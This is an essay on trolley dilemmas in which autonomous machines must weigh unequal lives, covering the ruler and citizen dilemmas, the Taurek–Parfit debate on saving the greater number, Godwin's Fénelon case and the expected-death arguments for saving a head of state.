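# Trolley dilemmas with unequal lives for autonomous machines: a ruler against several others, one citizen against many foreigners

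## The two dilemmas and what a machine's choice can reveal

A trolley dilemma is an imagined emergency in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. Philosophers have debated such cases since the 1960s to work out when a person may cause a death, and psychologists later used them to study how people make moral judgments. The possible victims are usually interchangeable strangers, but in more recent work a machine must choose between a head of state and several ordinary people, or between one citizen of its owner's country and many foreigners. Researchers want to know whether the machine gives every life the same weight, and whether it should.

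### The trolley case

The first version of the trolley dilemma appeared in Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought it clear that the driver should steer toward the one. Yet most people would be appalled if a judge framed and executed an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever happens, and so should injure as few people as possible, while the judge would injure one man in order to help others.

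Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), discussed the contrast in terms of killing and letting die, then challenged that explanation. The course notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* reproduce her example of Frank, a passenger who can turn the trolley after its driver has died of shock. A driver who stays on course kills five people, but if Frank does nothing, he only lets the five die. If he turns the trolley, he kills one. Thomson assumed that anyone who allows the driver to turn will also allow Frank to turn. If so, the difference between killing and letting die cannot be the whole explanation.

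Driverless trains made the trolley case an engineering problem. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, pointed out that such trains already ran at airports and on some metro lines, and that dilemmas like Foot's would become more likely as rail networks grew more complex. They also raised the question of unequal lives, asking whether information that five railway workers were on one track and a child on the other should affect where the software steers the train. Cars have since replaced trains as the standard example. A human driver reacts in a fraction of a second, whereas a manufacturer can decide years ahead how every car it sells will behave. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) observes that an autopilot has to act somehow even if nobody has decided what it should do.

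Critics reply that real cars will never meet such simple cases, that engineers will not program cars by starting from moral principles, and that driverless cars raise more urgent problems. Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, grants that other problems exist but thinks the cases can still show engineers which features of a situation matter morally. This is the better defence of dilemmas with unequal lives, because hardly anyone expects a car to have to choose between a president and four commuters. Such a dilemma includes a president to test whether rank affects the choice at all.

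### Stating the dilemmas

In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes the standard case as one in which the one person is equal to each of the five "in all morally relevant respects". Kamm compares such cases to scientific experiments because philosophers design them so that rival principles imply different answers. Thomson (1985) notes in *The Trolley Problem* that the people may not be equal in this way. If the five are gangsters dressed as workmen who have tied the sixth man to the other track, it might be better for the trolley to hit the five.

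The ruler dilemma and the citizen dilemma involve a deliberate inequality between the lives at stake, and people disagree about whether it matters morally. A standard form of each follows.

In the ruler dilemma, a runaway vehicle is heading for a head of state. If the machine does nothing, the head of state dies. If the machine diverts the vehicle, several ordinary citizens of the same country die instead.

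> In the citizen dilemma, a runaway vehicle is heading for one citizen of country A, and the machine's owner is also a citizen of A. If the machine does nothing, the person in the vehicle's path dies. If it diverts the vehicle, many citizens of country B die instead.

"Machine" here means any artificial system that selects between outcomes, such as a car's planning software, a logic program, or a language model answering a question. Both dilemmas force a choice between exactly two options. The citizen dilemma includes an owner because a machine has no nationality of its own, so the case has to specify whose fellow citizen is in danger.

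The statement also has to specify who dies if the machine does nothing. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) does this for its own unequal case, in which five people already near death die if the operator does nothing and a young child dies if the operator acts. If the default in the ruler dilemma is swapped, so that the vehicle is heading for the several citizens and diverting it kills the head of state, the possible deaths are the same but the moral question changes. In the first version, the machine can save the ruler only by sending the vehicle at people who were in no danger. Someone could think a ruler's life is worth ten others and still be unwilling to do that. In the swapped version, the ruler survives if the machine does nothing, and a designer who values every life equally might choose that because they are reluctant to have the machine kill anyone.

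Thomson ended up close to this position. Kamm reports that Thomson reversed her earlier view in 2008 and held that a mere bystander may not turn the trolley toward the one person. A machine that followed this later view would spare the one person in the swapped version, whether that person was a ruler or a street sweeper.

How much the swap matters depends on whether the machine is more like the bystander or the driver. Thomson's 2008 article, which Kamm quotes, describes a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead. If the motorist lets go of the wheel and the car runs the five down, it would be absurd for the motorist to claim merely to have let them die. If a driverless car is like that motorist, both of its options are killings and the default loses much of its importance. Woollard argues that nobody can yet say whether it is. People treat an ordinary driver as doing what the car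 does, even if the driver freezes at the wheel, but no one has quite that relation to a driverless car. Societies may have to settle by convention whether its owner, its maker or the car itself counts as doing the harm. Woollard rejects simply declaring that the constraint against doing harm does not apply to such cars. Until the question is settled, experimenters do best to run both versions of each dilemma and compare the results.

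### Telling number, status and nationality apart

If a machine saves a president and five other people die, that choice alone does not show why. The machine may favour presidents, which is the natural reading. Perhaps it leaves every vehicle on its course, and this one was already heading for the five. Perhaps the five were foreigners, and the machine would have saved any citizen over them. A programming error that reversed the count, so that the machine always saved the smaller group, would produce the same result. A thousand more choices of the same kind would not separate these explanations, because the features would still change together.

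Thomson's 1976 article opens with a method some philosophers use to test whether killing is worse than letting die. They construct two cases that are as alike as possible in everything else. Alfred kills his wife by putting cleaning fluid in her coffee, and Bert only lets his wife die. If the two men seem equally bad, that counts against the claim that killing is worse. The same method works for a runaway vehicle, using cases that differ as little as possible except in who the victims are.

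| One side | Other side | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One citizen | Five citizens | Number |
| The ruler | One citizen | Status |
| One citizen | One foreigner | Nationality |
| The ruler | Five citizens | Number and status |
| One citizen | Five foreigners | Number and nationality |
| The ruler | Five foreigners | All three |

If a machine saves the ruler over one ordinary citizen, no matter which of them is in the vehicle's path, then status made the difference. But the rows where the two sides differ in only one way are not enough by themselves, because nationality might sway a machine only when the numbers are equal. The third row would then suggest a bias that disappears in the fifth. Status is also hard to separate from other factors. Unless the description says otherwise, a ruler is probably older than the average citizen, and the ruler's death may affect people who are nowhere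 near the vehicle.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) applied the method to a small language model from Meta. The prompts repeated one trolley case, changing only the lone person on the side track. The model recommended pulling the lever, which would kill that person, when the person was a foreign visitor, a child, an elderly person, a wealthy person or a convicted criminal. In another variant, it made no recommendation and left the decision to personal values, an option a moving car does not have.

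With five people on the main track, the model's recommendation to pull the lever shows at most that it counts the lone person as less than five people. It could count the child as three people and the criminal as half a person and still make the same recommendation for both. Its identical recommendations for the visitor, the child and the criminal therefore don't show that it gives them the same weight.

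### Reading a weight from a switching point

To find how much weight a machine gives the ruler's life, an experimenter keeps the kinds of people the same and varies the number of others. Suppose the machine saves the ruler over one, two or three others, but not over four. Assume also that it saves the side with the larger total, where each ordinary life counts as 1 and the ruler's life counts as *w*. Then *w* is at least 3, because the machine saves the ruler over three others, and at most 4, because it saves four others over the ruler. If the machine weighted all lives equally, *w* would be 1 and it would save two or more others over the ruler.

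If that range is too wide, a choice between two rulers and seven ordinary people will narrow it, since the machine should save the rulers only if *w* is above 3.5. In the citizen dilemma the steps can be much larger. If a machine saves one citizen over 100 foreigners but not over 1,000, its exchange rate (the number of foreign lives it treats as equal to one citizen's) is between 100 and 1,000, and further trials can keep halving that range. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* asks what a similar rate ought to be when it asks how many elderly people should compensate for one teenager.

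The choice of who dies by default can distort the estimate of the ruler's weight. For example, a machine might count the ruler as 3.5 ordinary lives but divert a vehicle only when doing so gains more than one ordinary life's worth. If the ruler dies by default, the machine will divert the vehicle to save the ruler when that kills one or two people, but not three, so the ruler's weight seems to lie between 2 and 3. If the others die by default, the machine will divert the vehicle to save them only when there are at least five, so the weight seems to lie between 4 and 5. Either experiment alone gives the wrong range. Averaging the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives a range of 3 to 4, which contains the true weight.

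Some machines' choices don't reveal a single weight for the ruler's life. A machine that saves the ruler however many others would die gives only a lower bound on that weight. A machine that flips a coin every time, as a few philosophers who doubt that numbers should count might recommend, has no switching point. One that gives the ruler up to save four people but saves the ruler over six is not adding up lives consistently. Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, in which case the switching point is best taken as the number of others at which the model saves the ruler in half of the runs.

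Even a clear result doesn't reveal the reason behind it. A machine might arrive at 3.5 because its designers thought rulers more valuable as people, or because it predicts that a ruler's sudden death would lead to two or three more deaths. The second reason appeals to instrumental value, the good that one person's survival does for others, and someone who insists that all lives have equal weight could accept it.

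### What is right, what people want and what a system does

Suppose careful tests show that a machine gives the ruler a weight between 3 and 4. This result describes the machine's behaviour. It takes moral argument to decide whether the machine ought to weigh lives this way, and surveys to find out what the public would like it to do. The three answers can easily differ. For example, the machine might count the ruler as 3.5 while most people want 1, and the best moral argument might favour either figure or neither.

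*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) separates the first two from an engineer's perspective. Once a society has worked out what an autonomous system should do, someone still has to ensure and verify that the system does it. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* similarly distinguishes why the driver may turn the trolley from what leads people to judge that the driver may. The two questions affect each other. Philosophers often argue from judgments about particular cases, and if psychologists found that something irrelevant was producing those judgments, the arguments would lose some support.

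LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, thinks researchers in machine ethics regularly confuse what people think is ethical with what is ethical. His main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars that collected nearly 40 million choices. Some of the researchers behind it later proposed automating ethical decisions with a voting system that aggregates people's opinions. Others have used the survey data as a benchmark, a test set for scoring their algorithms. LaCroix objects that such a score measures how closely a system agrees with the average respondent, and that calling the result "ethical" treats a fact about opinion as a fact about morality. He allows that someone who denies that there are moral facts may see public acceptance as the best target available. Researchers who take that view should still say that they are measuring acceptance.

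That much seems right, but LaCroix also claims that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design, which is harder to accept. Foot thought the tram driver's choice had an obvious answer, and Thomson wrote in 1985 that everybody she had asked agreed that the driver may turn. LaCroix's objection to the benchmarks does not depend on the stronger claim, because a dilemma can have a right answer that most respondents get wrong.

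## Arguments about whether the larger number should be saved

A machine that gives every life a weight of 1 and adds up the weights will save five people rather than one. Most philosophers think a human rescuer should save the five too. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that a rescuer could care equally about all six people and still have no duty to save the five. The paper started a debate that has lasted nearly fifty years, and Taurek's critics still disagree about where his argument goes wrong.

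### Taurek and the scarce drug

Taurek borrows his main example from Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. The owner hasn't promised the drug to anyone and has no special duty to any of the six, such as a doctor's or a parent's. Taurek also sets aside cases in which one person's survival matters greatly to others, for example because that person is about to negotiate a lasting peace.

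The usual argument for saving the five is that five deaths are worse than one, and the owner ought to prevent the worse outcome. Taurek considers an owner who knows and likes David. Many people think this owner may give David the drug, but liking someone is a weak excuse for letting a far worse thing happen. If the five had signed a contract for the drug, nobody would think that the owner's fondness for David excused breaking it. So either the owner does wrong by saving David, or there was never a duty to save the five.

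Taurek thinks there is no duty to save the larger number. Suppose David owns a drug that he needs to survive but that could save five other people instead, and someone tells him that it would be worse for the five to die than for him to. David can ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but better for David. Taurek thinks David does nothing wrong by keeping his own drug. And if David may put his own survival first, Taurek sees no reason why a different owner would be wrong to give the drug to David.

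The part of the argument that matters most for machines explains why extra people on one side change nothing. It goes roughly like this:

1. What matters about each death is the loss to the person who dies.
2. Each of the six would lose the same thing, their own life.
3. Nobody would suffer all five losses. A death is no worse for the person who dies because four others die as well.
4. So giving the drug to the five would not spare anyone a greater loss than David's.
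5. An owner who is equally concerned for all six therefore has no reason to prefer either side, and can express that concern by giving everyone an equal chance.

Taurek contrasts people with objects in a burning house. If five objects were in one room and a sixth, just as valuable, in another, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. He thinks it is wrong to value people this way, because their losses matter for what they mean to the people themselves. He would therefore flip a coin to choose between saving David and saving five other people, and he would do the same if there were fifty others.

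Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek doesn't claim that everyone must flip a coin. On Muñoz's reading, the drug's owner may save David outright or save the five outright, but may not save only one of the five and let the other four die for no reason.

Taurek treats public rescue services differently. In his example, a coast guard captain has to choose between saving many people at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful at the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and they may have agreed to a policy in advance. Islanders who don't know where they will be during an eruption improve their own chances of rescue by agreeing that the ship should save as many people as possible, and they can agree to this without accepting that more deaths are worse. But this justification fails if a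 minority already know that they live in the south. Taurek thinks they could reject the policy for the same reason they would reject one that put managers or people with high IQs first.

A rule that a manufacturer installs in every car is more like the captain's orders than like a private stock of medicine. If everyone were equally likely to end up in the larger group, Taurek could accept a car programmed to save the larger number. But someone who nearly always walks alone resembles the southern islanders, and could complain that the rule was written for people who travel in groups.

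### Parfit's reply

The best-known answer came a year later in *Innumerate Ethics*, where Parfit (1978) argued that David's permission to keep the drug is agent-relative, meaning that it lets David save *himself* but doesn't pass to a stranger who happens to be holding the drug. Parfit says something similar about a friend whom the owner loves, since losing that friend would be a terrible loss to the owner, but an owner who would lose nothing either way has no such excuse.

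Parfit uses another of Taurek's cases to show what follows from denying this. Taurek thinks people may keep their own arm rather than save a stranger's life. He also thinks a third party may take either person's side, so he must accept, and does accept, that the third party may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Parfit expects most readers to reject that conclusion, and with it the idea that such permissions pass from one person to another. A machine could hardly use David's excuse anyway, because it has no friends and, on most views, no life of its own to lose. The citizen dilemma raises the question of whether its owner's ties could give it such an excuse.

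Parfit also defends adding up losses. One person can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse than a single migraine, because they would involve more suffering in total. Parfit thinks "total" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each. Nobody feels that total, but someone who has fifty headaches over a year never feels them all at once either. Taurek may mean only that the total doesn't matter morally when the suffering is spread across different people. He would then be claiming that a harm to one person is just as bad as the same harm to each of a million, and Parfit can't find an argument for this that he thinks people should accept.

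Taurek's view appeals partly because of a different idea, that no number of headaches should outweigh one person's agony. Parfit shows that people can keep some version of this idea and still count numbers, for instance by giving priority to whoever would be worst off. That would put the person in agony ahead of the crowd with headaches, but it would not help David, because the five face death too.

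Taurek had said that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answered, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He grants in a footnote that there is some case for flipping a coin, since it would give David, the one person on the smaller side, a chance, but he thinks the five lives outweigh that reason. David's position is unlucky, but a coin toss wouldn't remove the bad luck and might only transfer it to the five.

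Muñoz uses voting rules to argue that equality supports neither Parfit nor Taurek. Suppose a rescuer can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and all three vote for their own survival. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait outvote Al. Under a unanimity rule, one option beats another only if everyone prefers it, so Al can block the other two, just as either of them could block him. Both rules are *anonymous*, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. Parfit's view resembles majority rule and Taurek's resembles unanimity, and neither gives anyone more power than anyone else. This seems right, and it means Parfit's slogan needs a further premise. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible", but not because it treats people unequally.

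### Can one more person break a tie?

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to supply the missing premise. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or B. Their claims are equally strong, so there is a tie and the rescuer may flip a coin. If C then joins B, a rescuer who still flips a coin is acting as if C weren't there. Walden's *Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* quotes Kamm's objection that this "seems to deny the equal significance of each person". If C is to count, C's presence has to break the tie, and the rescuer should save B and C. In the drug case, David's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and nothing balances the claims of the other four.

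Kamm and Scanlon wanted to reach this conclusion without aggregation, the combining of different people's claims into a larger one. Critics reply that their argument combines claims anyway. C's claim is no stronger than A's, so comparing only those two would produce another tie. C's claim breaks the tie only because B's already balances A's, so B's and C's claims seem to outweigh A's together. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, doubts that anyone who refuses to combine claims can derive a duty to save the larger group, and rejects Kamm and Scanlon's attempt.

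A defender can answer that C's complaint belongs to C alone, since C objects to being ignored and doesn't need to mention B and C's combined loss. A has no matching complaint, because the rescuer took A's claim into account by balancing it against B's. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) traces the rival arguments to different conceptions of pairwise comparison, the method of setting one person's claim against another's. If every comparison has to look at two people in isolation, a group can never win, but if balanced claims can drop out, C's claim remains and decides whom to save.

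That answer works only if flipping a coin ignores C, and it isn't clear that it does. The coin gives C the same even chance of living as A. A follower of Taurek can also say that C counts, because it would be wrong to save B and leave C to die when the rescuer could save both, but that C's presence doesn't break ties. Muñoz compares this with a two-thirds majority rule, under which one extra vote may not break a deadlock, even though it still counts. The tie-breaking argument will persuade people who already think a second death makes things worse, but Taurek denied that. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on aggregation "seemed to me least satisfactory".

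Some extra benefits are also too small to break a tie. In a case of Kamm's, a rescuer can save one person's life, or save another person's life and cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think the rescuer should still flip a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, explain that the first person would otherwise have to give up a fair 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. Saving a second life matters far more than curing a sore throat, but on their account, letting it break the tie still takes that chance away from the person on the smaller side.

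Otsuka has a different argument against people who refuse to count, based on a case where their preferences are circular. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. Each of three patients would regain both arms from one pill and nothing more from a second. The fourth patient would regain one limb per pill, up to three. Suppose the doctor is about to give all the pills to the fourth patient. Moving one pill to another patient would restore two limbs instead of one, so the doctor should move it, and should move the other two to the remaining patients for the same reason. Three people will then regain two limbs each. But the fourth patient could have regained three, more than any of the others will, so a doctor who ignores numbers will want to give all the pills back.

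Taurek could avoid the circle, since he denies that a rescuer must always prefer the larger benefit, but then he must accept that a rescuer may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Otsuka admits that people who think numbers matter may face a circle too. He imagines 26 buttons, each of which spares twice as many people as the one before from a slightly milder pain. Each button looks better than the one before, yet most people would choose the first, which spares one person the worst pain, over the last, which spares about 34 million people the mildest.

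### One against five under three rules

A compromise between counting lives and flipping a coin gives each side a chance in proportion to its size. The rescuer numbers the six people, rolls a die, and saves the person whose number comes up, along with everyone who can survive with them. The philosopher Jens Timmermann has called this kind of lottery "individualist". The table compares the three rules for the drug case.

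| Rule | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count lives | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1.67 |

Flipping a coin leads to many more deaths on average as the larger group grows. With one person against fifty, the average is 25.5 deaths for the coin and about 1.96 for the proportional lottery. The lottery's average stays below two however large the group gets, because the chance of saving the one person shrinks as the number who would die rises.

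Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, says the lottery has nonetheless had perhaps the least support of the three, and defends it against objections from Scanlon and others. Parfit's remark about luck counts against both the lottery and the coin toss. The lottery doesn't satisfy Taurek either, since he denies any duty to give the larger group a better chance, as *Don’t Count on Taurek* notes. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, suggests another middle position, in which numbers matter but a coin toss can still be right when the difference is small. This is quite plausible when there are 1,000 people on one side and 1,001 on the other.

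Counting lives instead of flipping a coin takes away David's 50% chance of survival and adds 50 percentage points to each of the five's chances. Because nobody gains more than David loses, someone who only compares one person with another has no reason to make the change, while someone who counts has five gains to set against one loss. A person who didn't know which of the six they would be should prefer counting, which gives them a 5/6 chance of living, against 1/2 with the coin and 13/18 with the lottery. This is the islanders' reason for sending the ship north, and it applies only while nobody knows which position they will be in.

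All three rules ignore who the people are. If David changed places with one of the five, or turned out to be a head of state, each side's chances would stay the same. But one rule leads to three times as many deaths as another, so an engineer can't decide what to build from the principle "treat lives equally" alone. The engineer also needs to know whether more deaths are worse and whether a chance of survival is worth giving to someone who will probably die, whatever the public thinks of machines that choose at random.

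A machine that saves a ruler over five citizens in one run out of six may be using a proportional lottery that gives the ruler no extra weight. An experimenter can test this by replacing the ruler with an ordinary citizen and checking whether the machine saves the one person equally often.

### When saving more people means killing someone

All six people in the drug case are already in danger, and whoever goes without the drug dies because there isn't enough for everyone. The arguments for saving the larger number are much weaker when a machine steers a vehicle at someone on an otherwise empty side street, because it kills a person who would have been unharmed.

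The tie-breaking argument doesn't apply here, because there is no tie for a second person to break. With one person ahead of the vehicle and one on the side street, few people would flip a coin. They would say that the machine should stay on its course, because it shouldn't kill one person merely to save another. Someone who wants the machine to turn when five people are ahead has to explain why their need overrides the other person's claim not to be killed, and how many people it would take.

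Parfit's defence of adding up losses doesn't explain this either. It supports the judgment that five deaths are a worse outcome than one, but people can accept that judgment and still think some ways of preventing the worse outcome are wrong. Taurek says that if the five attacked David and took his drug, they would be "murderers", even though more people would survive. The person on the side street is already safe, much as David already has his drug.

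An argument from advance agreement seems more promising. If everyone were equally likely to be any of the six, each person would cut their risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6 by agreeing that the machine should turn. But the same reasoning would support killing a healthy patient to give their organs to five others, and hardly anyone accepts that. Randomising is no kinder, because although a coin toss gives David some hope of rescue, it would give the person on the side street a 50% chance of being killed.

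If a driverless car is like Foot's driver, a choice between one person and another is again a tie, and the arguments about the drug apply fairly well. If the car is more like a bystander, a designer who wants it to turn toward the smaller group also needs an argument that killing them is permissible.

In the standard ruler dilemma, a machine would stay on course whether it counts lives or refuses to kill. Only the swapped version, with the several citizens in the vehicle's path, can show which rule it follows.

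## Arguments about saving a ruler instead of several others

None of the rules for the drug case depends on who the six people are. The English political philosopher William Godwin thought a rescuer should give great weight to who the people in danger are. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), which Clemit describes in *Political Justice* as a founding text of philosophical anarchism, Godwin imagined a fire that threatens an archbishop and a servant. The case contains two arguments for saving an important person, and only one of them implies that lives have unequal weight.

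### Archbishop Fénelon and the servant

François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, is in a burning building with a servant, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* gives the version in which the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. Anarchy Archives' *Of Justice* reproduces a later wording, with a valet who might be the rescuer's brother, father or benefactor. Godwin would save Fénelon in every version, for these reasons:

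1. Justice means impartial treatment, which depends only on the qualities of the person who receives help and on what the helper can do.
2. Fénelon has more worth than the servant, because his higher faculties make him capable of a more refined happiness.
3. Fénelon's survival will do more good for other people. He has just thought of *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice.
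4. A family tie to the rescuer does not make the servant's life any more valuable.

Godwin even thought that the valet ought to choose his own death over Fénelon's.

The second and third reasons are independent, as small changes to the case show. If Fénelon had already published *Telemachus* and meant to write nothing more, his survival might do no more good than the valet's, but he would still have the higher faculties. If the valet were the only person who knew that someone had poisoned the town well, saving the valet would do more good, whatever his faculties. Only the claim about worth conflicts with giving each life equal weight, because the other reason appeals to Fénelon's instrumental value.

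The claim about worth is hard to defend. The valet would lose his whole life, as Fénelon would, and it isn't clear why a capacity for finer pleasures should entitle anyone to be rescued first. Even if it did, it would give little reason to save rulers, who come to power by birth, election or force rather than by any test of their faculties. The case for saving a ruler has to rest on how the ruler's survival would benefit others.

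The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Godwin tied that good to the growth of truth and wisdom, so his position looks more like perfectionism, which values the development of human excellence, than like utilitarianism. Counting deaths is a cruder measure, but people who disagree about wisdom can still agree on how many people died.

### Counting the deaths in a crisis

Suppose a machine can save either a ruler or *n* other people, all of whom are already in danger. If it saves the ruler, *n* people die. If it saves the others, the ruler dies, and that death may start a crisis such as a civil war. Let *D* be the number of people who would die in the crisis, and *p* the amount that the ruler's death adds to the chance of it. On average, saving the others then leads to 1 + *pD* deaths. Saving the ruler leads to fewer deaths only if

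*pD* > *n* − 1

The left-hand side is the average number of later deaths the machine prevents by saving one person instead of *n*, and the right-hand side is the number of extra people who die at once. With five others and a crisis that would kill 10,000 people, the left-hand side is larger when *p* is above 4/10,000, or 1 in 2,500.

*p* is the difference between two chances and is easy to overstate. If the country has a 3% chance of civil war with the ruler alive and a 3.1% chance with the ruler dead, *p* is only 0.001. The table shows how large *p* must be before the machine should save the ruler.

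| Others who would die | Crisis kills 100 | Crisis kills 10,000 | Crisis kills 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 50 | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20,000 |

On this argument, the ruler counts as 1 + *pD* ordinary people, so a weight of 3.5 corresponds to an average of 2.5 further deaths.

The formula leaves out the consequences of the other deaths. One of the five may be a surgeon or the only parent of young children, and a complete calculation would weigh the effects of those deaths against the effects of the ruler's death. The formula also assumes that everyone is already in danger, which isn't true in the standard ruler dilemma.

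### A successor, a monarch and a tyrant

The argument favours some rulers much more than others. Persad and du Toit point out in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits* that many chief executives are productive but inessential, because someone else could take over with little long-term loss. The same may be true of a president, however able, whose deputy can take the oath within the hour. If the president's death adds one chance in 10,000 of a crisis that would kill 10,000 people, it adds one expected death to the president's own. The president then counts as two people, and the machine should save the five.

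A ceremonial monarch makes even less difference to the chance of a war, since the monarch doesn't decide whether to fight one and everybody knows who comes next. The main effect of the monarch's death would be grief, perhaps among millions of people. The inequality leaves this out because it counts only deaths. But a consequentialist, who judges choices entirely by their results, has no obvious reason to ignore grief, and if enough people mourned for long enough, their sadness might outweigh five deaths.

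With a tyrant, *pD* can be negative. If the tyrant's death would save three other lives on average, *pD* is −3 and the tyrant's weight is −2. A machine that followed the formula would let the tyrant die even if it could save the tyrant without sacrificing anyone else. But some tyrants' deaths start wars between would-be successors, and then the machine might have to save the tyrant instead of five of the tyrant's subjects.

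In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken studied assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, using the luck involved in whether an attempt succeeds to isolate the effect of a leader's death. Successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves toward democracy. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that a leader's death makes a country worse off. But an average over more than a century is a weak guide to any one ruler, and a move toward democracy can't be converted into a number of lives.

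### Benefits that may not count

The monarch's mourners raise a problem that Kamm has written about for decades. Kamm thinks that when people's lives compete, some benefits to others, such as a cured sore throat, should not affect the choice, and calls these irrelevant utilities. Cohen (2012), in *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution*, explains that saving a third person's leg would be relevant. In Martín Farrell's version, a runaway train will either kill Juan and end up in a ditch, or kill Pedro and destroy a bed of flowers that many people enjoy. Kamm thinks it would be wrong to send the train toward Juan to save the flowers.

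Public grief and a fall in share prices look a lot like the flowers. According to course notes from Pomona College, Kamm reasons similarly about Covid-19 in *Pandemic Ethics*, rejecting the idea that small harms to many people can together outweigh a large harm to a few.

Consequentialists reply that societies make such trades all the time. In an example Cohen reports from the philosopher John Broome, Britain's National Health Service hands out millions of painkillers for headaches, and because its budget is limited, somebody's life will not be saved as a result. Cohen adds that a person could reasonably buy health insurance covering a lifetime of headache pills but not an expensive, life-saving transplant. If avoiding headaches can outweigh a risk to one's own life, why not a risk to someone else's? One possible answer, which Cohen mentions without being sure of it, is that what people choose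 for themselves may differ from what they owe one another.

Even if Kamm is right about sore throats, deaths in a civil war can't be excluded because of the size of the loss, since they are as bad for the people who die as deaths under a vehicle. But they differ in that they may never happen. In a country of 50 million, an added chance of 0.001 that 10,000 people will die raises each citizen's own risk of death by an average of 1 in 5 million, while each of the five in danger now faces certain death. If the machine compares people by the risk each one faces beforehand, it will favour the five however many citizens there are. If it compares them by what happens to those who eventually die, the crisis victims' claims are as strong as anyone's, though there is only one chance in 1,000 that there will be any victims. A serious objection to the first method is that it would also favour saving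 one identified patient over vaccinating a million people to prevent ten deaths.

Kamm has another reason for excluding benefits, and this one does apply to deaths. In *Are there irrelevant utilities?*, Kamm (1998) distinguishes people who need aid directly from people who need it only indirectly. Brock's *Separate spheres and indirect benefits* discusses two of Kamm's cases. In the first, a scarce drug can save either A or B, and B is a fast runner who would carry a share of it to C. Kamm thinks it fair to prefer B, because C needs the drug as much as A does. In the second, B is a surgeon and C needs an operation. Kamm thinks preferring B would be unfair to A, because C doesn't need the drug, only a surgeon who has taken it.

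The future victims of a civil war are like the surgeon's patient. Where the vehicle goes matters to them only because they need the ruler alive. On Kamm's view, it would be unfair to let their deaths decide the choice.

du Toit and Millum (2016), in *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?*, find no good reason for treating indirect benefits differently. Kamm limits a resource to the purpose for which someone designed it, but people can describe that purpose in several ways. The drug cetuximab treats certain cancers and also prolongs lives, and nobody designed a kidney at all. Steering is even harder to fit into such a scheme, since it has no obvious purpose narrower than getting people where they are going without hurting anyone.

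Du Toit and Millum also compare two choices about a single dose of a drug. In the first, the dose can save either C or both D and E, who need half a dose each. In the second, it can save either C or D, and E is D's sick child, who will die without D's care. In both cases, two people die if C gets the drug, and Du Toit and Millum think that if C has a complaint about not getting it, the complaint is the same in both. This seems right. A ruler differs from D mainly because it is very uncertain whether anyone else will die if the ruler does.

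### Fairness to people who hold no office

Brock uses Broome's distinction between claims and other reasons. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to them. A commuter and a ruler in equal danger have equal claims to rescue. The chance of preventing a war may be a good reason to save the ruler, but nobody owes it to the ruler to prevent a war, so this reason doesn't strengthen the ruler's claim. Passing over the commuter for that reason is therefore unfair.

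Brock also considers Kant's principle that people must not treat anyone merely as a means. The ruler has little to complain about, since the ruler benefits from being useful, but the commuter loses the chance of rescue for not being useful enough.

A hospital in Seattle adopted such a policy in 1962. As du Toit and Millum recount, its new dialysis centre could treat only 17 patients, at a time when about 10,000 Americans were dying of kidney failure each year. A committee excluded anyone who was over 45 or couldn't afford the treatment, then compared the other candidates' education, income, occupation, number of dependants and capacity to help others. Critics came to call it the "God Committee". The organisation that distributes donor organs in the United States now considers patients' medical condition, time on the waiting list and distance from the organ. Participants in *What are the views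 of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker criteria* found a patient's social value the least acceptable way to break a tie for critical care, because they thought it subjective and likely to lead to discrimination.

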